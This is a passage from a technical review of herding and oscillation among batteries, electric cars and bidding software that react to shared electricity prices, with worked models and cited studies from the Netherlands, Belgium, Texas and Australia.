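Demand still varied sharply when prices were steadier. When Krause and colleagues reduced the standard deviation to 5 per cent of the average price, demand differed a thousandfold across a price range equal to only 20 per cent of the average, because the consumers' limits had adjusted to the narrower range. A small price change can therefore set off a huge response, provided that consumers can wait a long time between purchases, all see the same price, and have not recently seen one as low. Recent prices matter because a low price satisfies the consumers who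 were waiting for it. Demand at the same price could differ more than tenfold, depending on the prices that came before.

Han, Witthaut and colleagues (2022), in *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response*, apply the idea to home batteries. Their controller follows a fixed rule without a forecast. It charges the battery when the market price is below

acceptable price = k + (q − k) × S

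where S is the battery's charge, from 0 for empty to 1 for full. In one of their runs, k is 40 cents and q is 20 cents, so an empty battery charges at any price below 40 cents, a half-full one below 30 and a nearly full one only below about 20.

Suppose 10,000 homes use 0.5 kW each on average and have batteries that charge at 2 kW. After a long spell of prices above 40 cents, every battery is empty, so all of them will start charging at the same price. The homes are drawing 5 MW from the grid. When the price falls from 41 to 38 cents, all the batteries start charging and the load jumps to 25 MW. A day earlier, the batteries held different amounts of charge, and the same fall would have started only some of them.

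In simulations by Han and colleagues, the total load without batteries never exceeded twice its average. With batteries, the load was most often close to either zero or the maximum, and the maximum grew in proportion to the number of homes. After a period of high prices, a peak could occur at a price near the average, when generation may still be scarce. Larger batteries made extreme peaks rarer but higher.

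Each household had a good reason to behave this way. With a 40 kWh battery, the best settings cut its average electricity cost by more than three quarters, so no owner would change them to help the grid.

In both models, the price follows a path fixed in advance, so a million simultaneous purchases do not make electricity more expensive, whereas in a real auction they would. The models show how devices synchronise when they follow a price they cannot affect, an assumption that is realistic for a single street but not for a whole country.

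### Prices that rise with the charging rate

A cost-minimising car has no reason to charge slowly if every kWh within an hour costs the same. It charges at full power in the cheapest hour, then at full power in the next cheapest, until it has enough. Valogianni, Ketter and Collins (2015), in *A Multiagent Approach to Variable-Rate Electric Vehicle Charging Coordination*, prove this and propose a price that rises with the charging rate r:

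price per kWh = base price + α × r

Suppose a car needs 10 kWh within two hours, and the base prices are 10 and 14 cents per kWh. With α = 0, it takes all 10 kWh in the first hour. With α = 0.5 cents per kW, doing the same would cost 10 × 15 = 150 cents. The cheapest plan is now to take 7 kWh in the first hour and 3 in the second, which costs 7 × 13.5 + 3 × 15.5 = 141 cents. A thousand such cars would draw 7 MW and then 3 MW, instead of 10 MW and then nothing, so the load on the grid is smoother even though the cars all still see the same prices and behave identically.

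Valogianni and colleagues simulated this with Dutch data on driving, household demand and electricity prices. Each car had an optimiser that planned its charging a week ahead. When prices varied only by the hour, the cars created a new peak between 2 and 3 a.m. With α = 1, the combined peak of household and car demand was 15 per cent lower than with purely hourly prices, and 17 per cent lower than with the charging habits recorded in the Netherlands at the time. It was still 36 per cent higher than without any cars.

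The design also includes a control program that learns the right α by trial. It raises α when the cars use more than planned and lowers it when they use less. But the published rule compares totals for the whole week, so it cannot directly detect whether the cars charged smoothly or all at once. The 15 per cent reduction came from a constant α, without any learning. The shape of the price prevented herding in the simulation, but the study has not shown that households would accept such a tariff.

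### Tariffs set by competing brokers

In the Power Trading Agent Competition (Power TAC), software brokers compete to sell electricity to more than 50,000 simulated customers in a medium-sized city. *Autonomous Electricity Trading Using Time-of-Use Tariffs in a Competitive Market* (Urieli and Stone, 2016) describes a competing broker that set a separate price for each of the 24 hours of the day. The broker started from the best single price, raised and lowered each hourly price by half a cent to see how predicted profit changed, and then moved all 24 prices in the direction that increased it. It repeated this process often during the game.

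Urieli and Stone tested their new broker in 200 games against each of the two best brokers from the 2014 final, both of which charged one price all day. Peak demand was 15 per cent lower than when the new broker also charged a single price. When two copies of the new broker played each other, the peak fell further, by about 19 per cent, but a price war left both with lower profits.

The researchers had expected that customers might all move to the cheapest hours. They saw no herding, even after switching off the features of the simulated customers that would have spread out their reactions. They attribute this to the broker's frequent replanning, which took the customers' response into account, and to the way the simulator measures discomfort. Discomfort grows with the square of the energy moved, so each customer usually spreads the shifted energy over several hours. This affects the customer's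 plan in the same way as a price that rises with the charging rate.

Both conditions are easier to meet in a simulator than in a city. The broker's forecasts of customer behaviour used the simulator's own customer models. When the broker ran without its forecast of how customers would shift their use, the peak fell by only about 3 per cent and the broker lost to its rival. A car owner may also feel no extra discomfort from moving a whole night's charging to 2 a.m., because the car is parked anyway.

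### National prices on local cables

Home batteries in the Netherlands can earn money from the national imbalance price by charging when the country has a surplus of electricity and discharging when it has a shortage. The local network may need the opposite. On a sunny day, a national shortage can make batteries discharge when their neighbourhood is already exporting as much solar power as its transformer can carry. On a winter evening, a national surplus can make them charge when local demand is already high because people are cooking.

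Van Cappellen and Groenewegen (2025) wrote *LS-netcongestie door kortetermijnmarktprikkels* for the association of Dutch network operators. In this report from the consultancy CE Delft, they estimated the extra load in six neighbourhoods of 100 to 230 homes. They started from measured load and added heat pumps and electric cars in a third of homes, which they consider realistic for 2030. Then they gave 10 per cent of homes a 5 kW battery and assumed that all the batteries followed the 2023 imbalance signals together.

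| Direction | Increase in yearly peak | Quarter-hours with extra peaks per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing power from the grid | 11–18% | 9–20 |
| Feeding power into the grid | 12–38% | 32–155 |

Van Cappellen and Groenewegen put the increase at about 10 to 30 per cent, in at most 100 to 200 quarter-hours a year, or about half a per cent of the time. The longest episodes lasted a little over an hour and a half. A transformer can often survive a quarter-hour of overload because it takes time to heat up, but a fuse may blow sooner and cut off the street's power.

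The operators' main difficulty is that they cannot predict these peaks. They know day-ahead prices hours in advance, but the imbalance price appears minutes before the batteries react, or even after the shortage has begun.

The estimate assumes that the batteries act together, and van Cappellen and Groenewegen call it exploratory. They expect the imbalance price to cause fewer of these peaks over time, because national imbalances are normally only 200 to 400 MW and a growing number of batteries will soon compete for the same small reward. They also warn that companies increasingly use home batteries in larger short-term markets, which could cause the same kind of local peak.

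### Chasing the peak hour

In Texas, large consumers pay for the transmission grid according to how much electricity they use at the peak of each month from June to September:

charge = total grid cost × own use at the peak / everyone's use at the peak

*Modeling Coincident Peak Pricing in Electricity Markets* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2023 coincident peak charge at about $67,000 per MWh used at the peak, at least ten times the energy price. Bitcoin miners and other large users that can pause therefore try to predict the peak and switch off in time. If enough of them shift their use to the same hour, that hour becomes the peak instead.

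Zhang and colleagues simulated this using demand from the 2023 peak day and flexible consumers with a combined load of 5,000 MW. Each consumer planned its use for the day to pay as little as possible, and revised the plan as the day went on. When consumers assumed that the others would stick to their latest plans, the peak fell by 2.15 per cent on average but rose by 1.08 per cent in the worst cases. When each consumer instead based its forecast on the average of what the others had done so far, the peak fell in every case, by 4.9 to 5.9 per cent. An average changes slowly, so the consumers did not all react to the same latest move.

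The peak rose when each consumer could use at most 20 per cent more than normal. Under that limit, a consumer that stops completely for one hour needs at least five other hours to catch up, and there are fewer quiet hours than that. Splitting the same flexible load among more consumers, up to 15, made little difference as long as they all followed the same rule.

Many large customers buy alerts from companies that rank the likely peak hours instead of making their own forecasts. In the simulation, a ranking based on normal demand lowered the original peak but created new peaks in nearby hours, because every customer avoided the same hours. A second forecaster predicted how customers would respond to the first ranking and ranked the hours that would then become peaks. The best result came when some customers followed one forecaster and the rest followed the other.

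Research that Zhang and colleagues cite suggests that the actual Texas charges have reduced peaks so far, although most of it relies on statistical estimates made afterwards. Flexible consumers were still a small part of demand in those years. The simulation is a warning about what could happen as their share grows.

### Do varied owners prevent herding?

The Alberta experiment suggests that differences in owners' cars, working hours and tastes aren't enough to stop their devices from running at the same time. Its participants lived in different places and drove different cars, but the cheap period still led them to charge at the same time. Bailey and colleagues also regrouped the cars so that owners with similar characteristics shared an imaginary transformer, as neighbours might. Overloads became more frequent in both the control and the time-of-use groups, so variety does lower the total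 load on a transformer. But the extra overload caused by the time-of-use reward stayed about the same.

Settings vary less than their owners' needs because people tend to keep the default, as most did on the Olympic Peninsula. Bids there still varied because room temperatures differed, but when a car app starts charging at 10 p.m. by default, there is no similar variation to spread out the start times.

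The size of the peak depends heavily on how often people plug in their cars. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviews 44 studies of price-driven charging. One of them, by Unterluggauer and colleagues, simulates the Danish city of Frederiksberg with every car electric. When owners charged every few days and all started at midnight, the peak rose by less than 32 per cent, about as much as with uncontrolled charging, but it rose by 183 to 215 per cent when every car charged on the same day.

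Prices can also reduce this kind of variety. Hirth's review covers a Norwegian simulation by Brockmann and colleagues, based on about 28,000 real charging sessions. They measured the combined peak of 100 cars as a share of the sum of the cars' individual peaks. This share was 20 per cent under a flat price, 31 per cent when charging followed hourly prices but owners plugged in as usual, and 54 per cent when owners chose the cheapest nights to plug in.

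Six of the 44 studies used field experiments or meter data, and five of them found a new peak. Their findings are stronger evidence than the simulations, but four of the five studied time-of-use tariffs or other charges with fixed steps, which almost guarantee a shared starting time.

Hirth has a better argument against large peaks, which holds even if owners are all alike. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they raise its price until other hours are just as cheap, and charging spreads out. Of the 38 simulations in the review, 34 left this out by fixing the price in advance, as did the models of Krause and Han. Hirth simulated 100 German homes with 2025 prices and gave half of them a price-optimised car that could also feed power back. With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260 per cent, adjusted for the extra electricity the cars used. When prices responded to all the cars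 in the country, it rose by 5 per cent. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) makes the same argument about home batteries.

This result removes much of the reason to fear national herding on day-ahead prices, but it has two weak points. The first is that the national price responds to the national fleet, so it gives weaker protection to a street with far more electric cars than average, and early buyers do tend to live near one another. When only a quarter of local grids had the cars, the peak in those grids rose by about 75 per cent even with responsive prices, compared with 260 per cent under fixed prices.

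Hirth also calculates prices for a market that has already settled. The households in the model know the prices for the whole month, and electricity retailers correctly predict how their customers will respond. Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not anticipate this response when they buy electricity. If they don't, the cars still charge together and the retailers have to correct the error in the short-term markets. The price feedback also has no effect under a tariff whose cheap hours stay the same all year, and it works only if the new price reaches the devices before they act. If the price arrives late, demand can swing back and forth between too high and too low.

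## Overshoot and oscillation when many bidders react to a delayed price

Passive balancing depends on firms learning quickly whether the grid has too much or too little power. The Belgian and Dutch system operators publish new figures every minute, but until late 2024 firms in both countries received them about two minutes late. With this delay, a firm may react to a shortage that other firms have already removed.

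Overshoot occurs when bidders' combined response is larger than the imbalance that triggered it. Suppose a power plant fails, leaving the grid 100 MW short and raising the imbalance price. Ten batteries of 30 MW each follow the same fixed rule, discharging at full power when the price is high and charging at full power when it is low. One battery would cut the shortage to 70 MW, but all ten together supply 300 MW, turning the shortage into a surplus of 200 MW.

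The batteries keep discharging for two minutes because the latest price they have still reflects the shortage. When the low price caused by the surplus arrives, they switch from supplying 300 MW to drawing 300 MW, which leaves the grid 400 MW short. Two minutes later the high price arrives and they discharge again. The grid can swing between a 200 MW surplus and a 400 MW shortage for a long time without any battery malfunctioning, because the batteries regain in one half of the cycle the energy they discharge in the other.

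The operator's reserves can make the swings larger. A battery reaches full power in seconds, but the automatic reserve may need up to five minutes. If the operator had already activated 100 MW of reserves to cover the original shortage, they would still be running when the batteries responded, and the surplus would be 300 MW instead of 200 MW.

The figures may also be out of date before the publication delay begins. According to TenneT's *Balance delta*, the Dutch publication gives the volumes and prices of the balancing energy TenneT has activated, and these lag behind the imbalance. Elia publishes the Belgian imbalance itself as well as the activated volumes, and Tolstrup and colleagues explain that firms need both because of this lag.

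### A simple model of the delay

Let x(t) be the shortage in minute t, with a surplus counted as negative. Suppose that bidders change their output each minute in proportion to the latest shortage they know about:

x(t+1) = x(t) − K × x(t − d)

Here d is the delay in minutes, and K is the combined strength of the bidders' response, in megawatts of extra output per megawatt of known shortage. If each of N bidders responds with strength k, then K = N × k. Ten bidders with k = 0.05 give K = 0.5, and thirty give K = 1.5. A market can therefore become unstable because more bidders join, even if nobody changes a setting.

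The shortage dies away only if K is positive and below a limit that depends on the delay:

K < 2 × sin(π / (2(2d + 1)))

| Delay d | Overshoot begins above | Swings stop dying away at | Length of one cycle at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | K = 1 | K = 2 | 2 minutes |
| 1 minute | K = 0.25 | K = 1 | 6 minutes |
| 2 minutes | K = 0.15 | K = 0.62 | 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | K = 0.07 | K = 0.28 | 22 minutes |

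With a one-minute delay, if the shortage changes by a constant factor z each minute, the equation becomes z² = z − K, so z = (1 ± √(1 − 4K)) / 2. When K is at most 0.25, both solutions are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the shortage fades without becoming a surplus. When K is above 0.25, the solutions are complex and the shortage oscillates, with the size of the oscillations changing by a factor of √K each minute. They shrink if K is below 1 and grow if K is above 1.

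The next table follows a shortage of 100 MW with a one-minute delay.

| Minute | K = 0.5 | K = 1 | K = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 0 | −50 |
| 3 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| 4 | −25 | −100 | −125 |
| 5 | −25 | 0 | 175 |
| 6 | −13 | 100 | 363 |

Bidders with K = 1 would remove the whole shortage in one minute if the price had no delay, but a one-minute delay makes the shortage return every six minutes indefinitely.

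In a real market, growing swings eventually level off, as in the example with ten batteries, because each battery has a maximum power. Real bidders also often respond in steps instead of proportionally. A battery with a price threshold doesn't respond until the price crosses the threshold, then moves its entire capacity, so K is effectively very large around that price. The model shows why more bidders and longer delays both make oscillation more likely, but it can't predict how many megawatts of batteries a particular grid can tolerate.

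### Gigawatt swings in the Netherlands

In March 2025 Netbeheer Nederland, the association of Dutch network operators, asked the Dutch regulator to limit how fast plants may change their output in response to TenneT's live data. An appendix to the proposal contains measurements of how the Dutch balance had deteriorated.

One morning, the national imbalance swung with an amplitude of 1 GW between 8 and 10 o'clock. Power measurements show that four large sites switched on and off very quickly during the same two hours. Because they switched at the same time, Netbeheer Nederland considers the weather an unlikely cause.

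The appendix also compares the imbalance in each minute with the imbalance over the whole quarter-hour, which shows how much the grid swings within the quarter-hour. The average difference rose from about 40 MW in November and December 2023 to about 60 MW in July and August 2024. Some of this increase may be seasonal, because solar output is much higher in summer. At a consultation meeting, TenneT said it expected seasonal effects and argued for using a full year of data to evaluate the new rule.

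On extreme days, TenneT activated reserves in both directions, which triggers the Dutch two-price rule, in up to 75 per cent of quarter-hours.

Batteries probably account for only part of the rapid switching. TenneT saw it mainly when prices for reducing output were low. When those prices are negative, firms earn money by generating less, and wind and solar parks can cut their output almost immediately. Two trade associations, Energie-Nederland and Energy Storage NL, confirmed that renewable generators as well as storage had recently joined passive balancing. They put the swings at 1 to 1.5 GW within a few minutes.

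The swings were large enough to affect the European grid's frequency, and other operators repeatedly raised the matter with TenneT. In November 2024 TenneT warned that the swings "pose a risk to the system stability of the entire continent" (Lips and Lens, 2025, *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*). The following month it temporarily lengthened the publication delay to five minutes.

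TenneT told the consultation meeting that a market reacting faster than its reserves will always amplify the swings. The trade associations accepted that the swings were real and harmful, but said nobody knew exactly what caused them. They also doubted that TenneT could prove whether a given plant had changed its output because of the live data.

The document does not describe the software involved, identify the four sites, give their size or specify what they generate or consume. A fixed price threshold would produce fast switching between zero and full power, but an optimiser can too, and so could a person at a screen if the changes were few enough. The measurements are strong circumstantial evidence that plants reacting to the same data caused the swings. They are not evidence about AI in particular, and nothing in them suggests that any bidder had learned its strategy.

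Home batteries were among the participants. *aFRR Bidding Strategies for Home Battery Aggregators* (Van Rooij, 2025) studied Zonneplan, a Dutch company that used its customers' batteries for passive balancing. The thesis links the swings to the sudden and simultaneous adoption of this strategy, though it analysed Zonneplan's revenue and not the causes of the national imbalance. Using data from January 2024 to March 2025, it found that revenue had been falling since August 2024, mainly because charging had become more expensive and partly because a growing number of quarter-hours had two prices.

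Falling revenue could solve the problem if it led enough bidders to stop reacting to the live data. VEMW, which represents large Dutch energy users, told the same consultation meeting that members who used to react to the data had recently done so less because the gains no longer justified the effort. But a Belgian simulation suggests that reacting can remain profitable well after it starts to harm the grid.

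### How many batteries were too many in a Belgian simulation

Passive balancing had a good record in Belgium before large batteries arrived. Tolstrup and colleagues report that after Elia adopted a single price, system imbalances returned to their 2009 level and stayed there, and contracted reserves remained stable while wind and solar capacity grew to 4.5 times its 2012 level. Other changes may have helped. Germany, which does not formally allow passive balancing, halved its reserves while its wind and solar capacity grew sixfold, and most research attributes the reduction to intraday trading, better forecasts and cooperation between its four operators.

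Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, simulated what would happen if more and more batteries reacted to the Belgian price. They used the imbalances and reserve bids of 2023 and repeated the following steps for every minute of the year:

1. The operator measures the imbalance and activates the cheapest reserves that cover it.
2. It calculates a provisional imbalance price from all the reserves it has activated so far in that quarter-hour.
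3. The price reaches the batteries about two minutes later.
4. The batteries charge, discharge or wait, which changes the imbalance that the operator measures next.

Each battery could run at full power for two hours. It followed a fixed rule with two price thresholds and operated at full power or not at all, within limits on stored energy and number of cycles. The researchers used 2022 prices to choose the thresholds, and set them differently for owners who cared only about expected profit and owners who also wanted to avoid the worst outcomes. Owners with a moderate attitude to risk held 60 per cent of the capacity, and risk-neutral and cautious owners held 20 per cent each.

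| Capacity of reacting batteries | Operator's balancing cost |
|---|---|
| 200 MW | about 12.5% lower than without them, the minimum |
| between 200 and 450 MW | rising again, but still below the starting level |
| 450 MW and above | higher than without them |

At first the batteries replaced expensive reserves, and extreme imbalances of more than 150 MW became rarer. As capacity grew, the batteries overshot more often, and the operator had to pay for reserves in the opposite direction. It did not recover the full cost from the firms responsible. Tolstrup and colleagues put Belgium's peak load at about 10 GW, so the batteries began to do more harm than good at a capacity below 5 per cent of peak load.

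Their owners still made money at that point. Profit per megawatt fell steeply as the first 200 MW joined and more slowly after that, but it stayed positive at 450 MW and above. An owner who looked only at the battery's earnings would have had no reason to stop. Once total capacity reached 100 MW, cautious owners earned more than moderate ones, possibly because their higher thresholds kept them out of situations where an overshoot was likely.

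### Why the settlement hides the swings

In the simulation, the imbalance measured each minute changed clearly as more batteries joined, while the quarter-hour averages barely changed. The earlier example shows why. With ten batteries, the grid alternates between a surplus of 200 MW and a shortage of 400 MW. The average over a complete cycle is a shortage of 100 MW, the same as before the batteries reacted, so quarter-hour records would not show their effect.

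The payments also don't reflect swings within a quarter-hour, because they depend on a battery's net deviation over the whole period. If a battery discharges 2 MWh and charges 2 MWh in the same quarter-hour, its net deviation is zero, so under a single price it neither earns nor pays anything in the imbalance settlement, however much it disturbed the grid.

Averaging also adds to the delay. The Belgian formula decides whether the system is short or long from the average imbalance since the quarter-hour began. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short for eight minutes and then has a 50 MW surplus for four. The average over the twelve minutes is still a shortage of 50 MW, so the price still rewards supplying more power four minutes after the shortage ended. A battery that responds correctly follows the price that will determine its payment, but it adds to the surplus.

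Battery owners may also have a reason to wait. Tolstrup and colleagues explain that the price signal is more reliable in the last minutes of the quarter-hour, and that a battery is fast enough to wait until then. A battery needs 20 MW to deliver 5 MWh evenly over a quarter-hour, but 100 MW to deliver it in the last three minutes. If many owners wait, their combined power can cause a large swing at the end of the period, even when they deliver no more energy than the grid needed on average.

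### Three ways to calculate the price

Bruninx and colleagues also tested whether a different price formula would reduce the swings. They compared the current Belgian formula with two that Elia had proposed.

Under the current formula, the price stays at a neutral level while the average imbalance is within 25 MW of zero, because Elia does not want firms to react to such small deviations. Outside that range, the price is based on reserve prices. During a shortage, it is the higher of the average price of the automatic reserves and the price of the most expensive manual reserve. The price can therefore jump when the imbalance moves from 24 to 26 MW.

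The smoothed formula removes this jump. It mixes the neutral price with the reserve price, and the weight of the neutral price is

w = exp(−(imbalance / 25)⁴)

Suppose the neutral price is €80 and the reserve price is €200. The current formula gives €80 at 24 MW and €200 at 26 MW. The smoothed formula gives about €120 at 20 MW, €156 at 25 MW and €185 at 30 MW.

The weighted formula addresses a different problem, which is that a very small amount of expensive reserve can determine the price for everyone. It weights the prices of automatic and manual reserves by the energy that each supplied. If 100 MW of automatic reserve costs €150 and 10 MW of manual reserve costs €400 over the same period, the current formula gives €400, while the weighted formula gives

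(100 × 150 + 10 × 400) / 110 = €173

In the simulation, the current and smoothed formulas led to lower costs when few batteries reacted, because their more extreme prices crossed the batteries' thresholds more often and the grid could still use the extra response. From 300 MW upwards, the weighted formula was cheapest, probably because its milder prices caused fewer overshoots. A strong price signal therefore goes from useful to harmful as flexible capacity grows, and a formula chosen for one level of capacity will suit a very different level less well.

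The choice of formula mattered less than the number of batteries. Costs fell and then rose under all three formulas. Bruninx and colleagues conclude that the operator should focus on preventing oscillations within the quarter-hour.

The 450 MW threshold is specific to the simulation, which left out reserves shared with neighbouring countries and recalculated reserves once a minute, whereas Elia does so every four seconds. The only plants it added were batteries. Their owners chose their own thresholds from a different year's prices and never changed them, even after a year of overshoots, though real owners probably would.

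Adapting is less certain to solve the problem. In earlier research, some of it using reinforcement learning, a single firm learned to account for its own effect on the price. In the example with ten batteries, such a firm would calculate that its 30 MW reduces the shortage from 100 to 70 MW, conclude that the price will stay high, and discharge. All ten would reason the same way and discharge together. To avoid the overshoot, each firm has to predict what the other nine will do.

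### Two firms that must guess each other's move

Lips and Lens studied this guessing problem with game theory. A power plant failure leaves the grid 200 MW short, and two firms can each supply 150 MW. If one firm reacts, the shortage shrinks to 50 MW and that firm gains g. If both react, they cause a surplus of 100 MW and each loses l. A firm that doesn't react neither gains nor loses.

The best outcome for either firm is to react alone. If the two could take turns, they would never overshoot. Without an arrangement of this kind, neither knows whose turn it is, and each may react with some probability p. Neither firm can improve on this if reacting and waiting have the same expected payoff:

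(1 − p) × g − p × l = 0, so p = g / (g + l)

Both firms react at once with probability p². Lips and Lens calculated g and l with a model of the German grid, including its automatic reserves, under both German and Dutch pricing. They then let the firms learn. Each firm keeps a score for reacting and another for waiting, updates the scores using the payoffs it received and, in part, those it missed, and tends to choose the option with the higher score. The table gives the share of cases in which both firms reacted, for plants that can reach full power in 15 seconds.

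| Time of decision within the quarter-hour | German pricing, calculated p² | German pricing, after learning | Dutch pricing, calculated p² | Dutch pricing, after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 14% | 16% | 13% | 14% |
| 5 minutes | 38% | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| 10 minutes | 49% | 25% | 35% | 19% |

Overreactions were less frequent under Dutch pricing, which uses the highest reserve price in the quarter-hour, than under German pricing, which uses an average. The Dutch method makes both gains and losses larger, and the larger losses discourage firms from taking the risk. Overreactions were also less frequent when firms decided early in the quarter-hour. When both firms react near the end, the surplus has little time to affect the price for that period, so the loss is small and the firms take more risks. Lips and Lens therefore argue that a longer publication delay, such as TenneT's,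 could backfire by moving decisions later into the quarter-hour.

They conclude that the risk is inherent in passive balancing, however an operator implements it. In their own results, though, the risk depends heavily on how the firms choose. The firms behind the learning results in the table sometimes picked the option with the lower score. When firms always picked the higher one, they usually settled into stable roles, with one reacting and the other waiting, and both reacted in less than 1 per cent of cases on average. Such roles would probably be harder to establish among dozens of firms that enter and leave the market.

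The study measured how often firms overreacted, not how large the resulting swings were, and this distinction matters when comparing fast and slow plants. Fast plants overreacted slightly less often because a mistake cost them more, but slow plants caused gentler changes in the reserves.

### Whether better data would help

If the delay model is right, publishing data sooner should reduce the swings. *Agent-Based Analysis of the Impact of Near Real-Time Data and Smart Balancing* (2025) supports this with simulations of many firms reacting to past imbalances of the German grid. This passive balancing considerably reduced the use and cost of reserves, but it generally made the frequency vary more, and in some simulations it brought the frequency closer to unsafe levels. The harmful effects were stronger when the data arrived late and when the operator published only a broad range for the imbalance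 instead of a precise figure.

A broad range is harmful for much the same reason as a shared threshold. If an operator publishes only that the shortage is between 200 and 400 MW, firms can't see it shrink from 390 to 210 MW. They keep adding power, then all learn at once that the shortage has fallen below 200 MW.

At the Dutch consultation meeting, Energie-Nederland asked whether firms would hold back on their own if TenneT published the imbalance in real time. TenneT agreed in principle that they would, but rejected publishing it because firms could also use the data to create an imbalance deliberately when that was profitable.

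Withholding live data would not remove the risk either. Firms could still react to forecasts or intraday prices, and they would be even less likely to notice that other firms had already corrected the problem. Doucet (2023), a dissertation on passive balancing in several countries, attributes dangerous imbalances of several gigawatts in Germany and Ukraine to firms pursuing market opportunities. It also finds that transparent real-time signals made balancing in Belgium and the Netherlands cost-efficient.

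### The same cycle over several days

A delay of a day can produce the same kind of oscillation as a delay of two minutes. Economists call this oscillation a cobweb, after the pattern that prices and quantities trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. In the classic case, farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price. A high price leads to a large harvest, which lowers the price, so farmers plant little the next year and the price rises again.

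Thomas and Tesfatsion (2018), in *Braided Cobwebs*, found this pattern in a simulated electricity market with 500 air-conditioned homes. An optimiser in each home receives the next day's hourly prices and plans the cooling to balance comfort against cost. A retailer buys the homes' electricity in the day-ahead auction. It must estimate demand before the current day is over, so for each hour it orders the amount the homes used in the same hour of the previous day.

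Monday's consumption therefore determines how much the retailer orders on Tuesday, and that order sets Wednesday's price. Tuesday's consumption sets Thursday's price in the same way. The paper describes the cobwebs as braided because this produces two separate cycles on alternating days.

For a given hour, the wholesale price is a + 2b × demand, so b measures how steeply the price rises with the quantity ordered. The homes use (c − retail price) / 2d, so a small d means that they respond strongly to price. The retailer adds a mark-up m to the wholesale price. If demand differs from its equilibrium by some amount, two days later the difference is

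new difference = −(b × (1 + m) / d) × old difference

The minus sign means that low demand on Monday leads to high demand on Wednesday. The cycle fades only if b is smaller than d / (1 + m).

Thomas and Tesfatsion illustrate the three possible outcomes with a = 14, c = 55.5, d = 0.25 and no mark-up. Demand starts at 11 MW.

| Day | b = 0.2 | b = 0.25 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 11 MW | 11 MW | 11 MW |
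| Wednesday | 74 MW | 72 MW | 70 MW |
| Friday | 24 MW | 11 MW | below zero |
| Sunday | 64 MW | 72 MW | – |

With b = 0.2, demand gradually approaches 46 MW. With b = 0.25, it alternates between 11 and 72 MW forever. With b = 0.3, the swings grow until the formula gives an impossible negative demand, meaning that the homes would switch off completely. If the retailer in the market with b = 0.2 added 25 per cent to the wholesale price, the limit for b would fall from 0.25 to 0.2, and that market would also cycle forever.

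As in the delay model, the market becomes unstable when buyers respond more strongly to an outdated price. Smarter devices do not prevent this. The simulated air conditioners plan a whole day ahead, but each one treats the announced price as fixed, and its plan leaves out how its consumption will affect the price two days later. Including that effect would not help an individual home, because its consumption changes the price too little to matter to its own bill.

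Thomas and Tesfatsion also found that, even when the cycles faded, households were worse off with hourly prices that included a mark-up than with a flat rate. The comparison favours the flat rate because they set it so that the retailer only broke even, while the mark-up gave the retailer a profit at the households' expense. It does not show that variable prices without a mark-up would harm households.

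The result depends most on the retailer's forecast. A real retailer would notice after a week that demand was alternating between high and low days, and would stop ordering yesterday's amount. It could also collect bids from the homes in advance, as the Olympic Peninsula project did. Thomas and Tesfatsion recommend more research on such two-way systems.

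## How battery bidding software behaves in a wholesale market

Owners of large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market submit bids both to charge and to discharge, so the market operator can account for the batteries' response before it sets a price. The retailer in the cobweb simulation did not have this information. The market has five regions (Queensland, New South Wales, Victoria, South Australia and Tasmania), each with its own price in Australian dollars. In the 2025–26 financial year the price could range from −$1,000 to $20,300 per MWh. The cap was $17,500 a year earlier, according to Energy-Storage.news' *New South Wales electricity prices hit AU$20,300/MWh cap*.

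Declan Kelly writes in RenewEconomy's *It's been a bad few months for battery bidding algorithms* that every large battery uses some form of bidding software. An owner without it would need a large team of traders to keep up with competitors.

### One bidding cycle

The cycle begins with a price forecast. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) forecasts the price for every five-minute interval of the next hour and updates them every five minutes. For later hours, it forecasts half-hourly prices and updates them every half-hour. Allan O'Neil, an energy consultant, explains in WattClarity's *With the benefit of hindsight* (2024) that AEMO calculates the forecasts from the bids firms have already submitted for those intervals. Bidding software almost certainly uses AEMO's forecasts, probably together with its own.

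The software then works out what the stored energy is worth. A gas plant's offer depends mainly on the cost of fuel, but a battery's depends on the later sale it would give up, because energy sold at 6 pm is no longer available at 8 pm.

Next, the software divides the battery's power among the ten price bands. A 100 MW battery might offer 50 MW at $400 and 50 MW at $5,000, and bid to charge whenever the price is below $20. The owner can also sell some of the same power in separate markets for reserves that stabilise the grid's frequency. Technical limits link these markets, so the amount a battery is generating can prevent it from providing reserves. On 20 April 2026, two Queensland batteries were generating 0.57 MW and 0.22 MW too much to provide one type of reserve. According to the AER's *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026), this removed 234 MW of cheap reserve from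 the market, and the price of that reserve jumped from under $2 to $15,800 per MW for five minutes.

Bids close 20 to 30 seconds before each run of AEMO's dispatch engine. The engine finds the cheapest combination of bids the network can carry, then sends each battery a target for its output at the end of the interval. The bidding software uses the new price and the battery's remaining charge to rebid for later intervals.

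A battery's owner can rebid many times for a single interval. On the morning of 27 January 2026, the Mannum battery in South Australia was running low. Between 6.38 and 7.58 am its owner, Epic Energy, submitted 13 rebids for the interval ending at 8.15, most of which changed the offer by less than 5 MW. Together, the rebids listed in the AER's *Significant electricity prices January to March 2026* (2026) withdrew the battery's full 100 MW.

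### When a battery should hold its charge

Suppose a 100 MW battery holds 100 MWh at 6 pm, and the price is $500. Later in the evening the price will either rise to $15,000 for an hour, with probability p, or fall to $100. The expected value of keeping one MWh is

p × 15,000 + (1 − p) × 100

This is more than $500 if p is above 400 / 14,900, or about 2.7 per cent. With a 10 per cent chance of a spike, a stored MWh is worth $1,590, and the software should not sell it for less. Software that plans only for the most likely later price, $100, would sell immediately.

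If the battery holds 200 MWh, it can still sell only 100 MWh during the one-hour spike. The software should sell the other 100 MWh now at $500, because it would sell for $100 later. An optimiser therefore has a reason to split a battery's offer between low and high price bands.

The calculation treats p as fixed, but p depends on what the other batteries do. A spike becomes more likely if they all sell now and less likely if they all wait.

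### Lower evening prices

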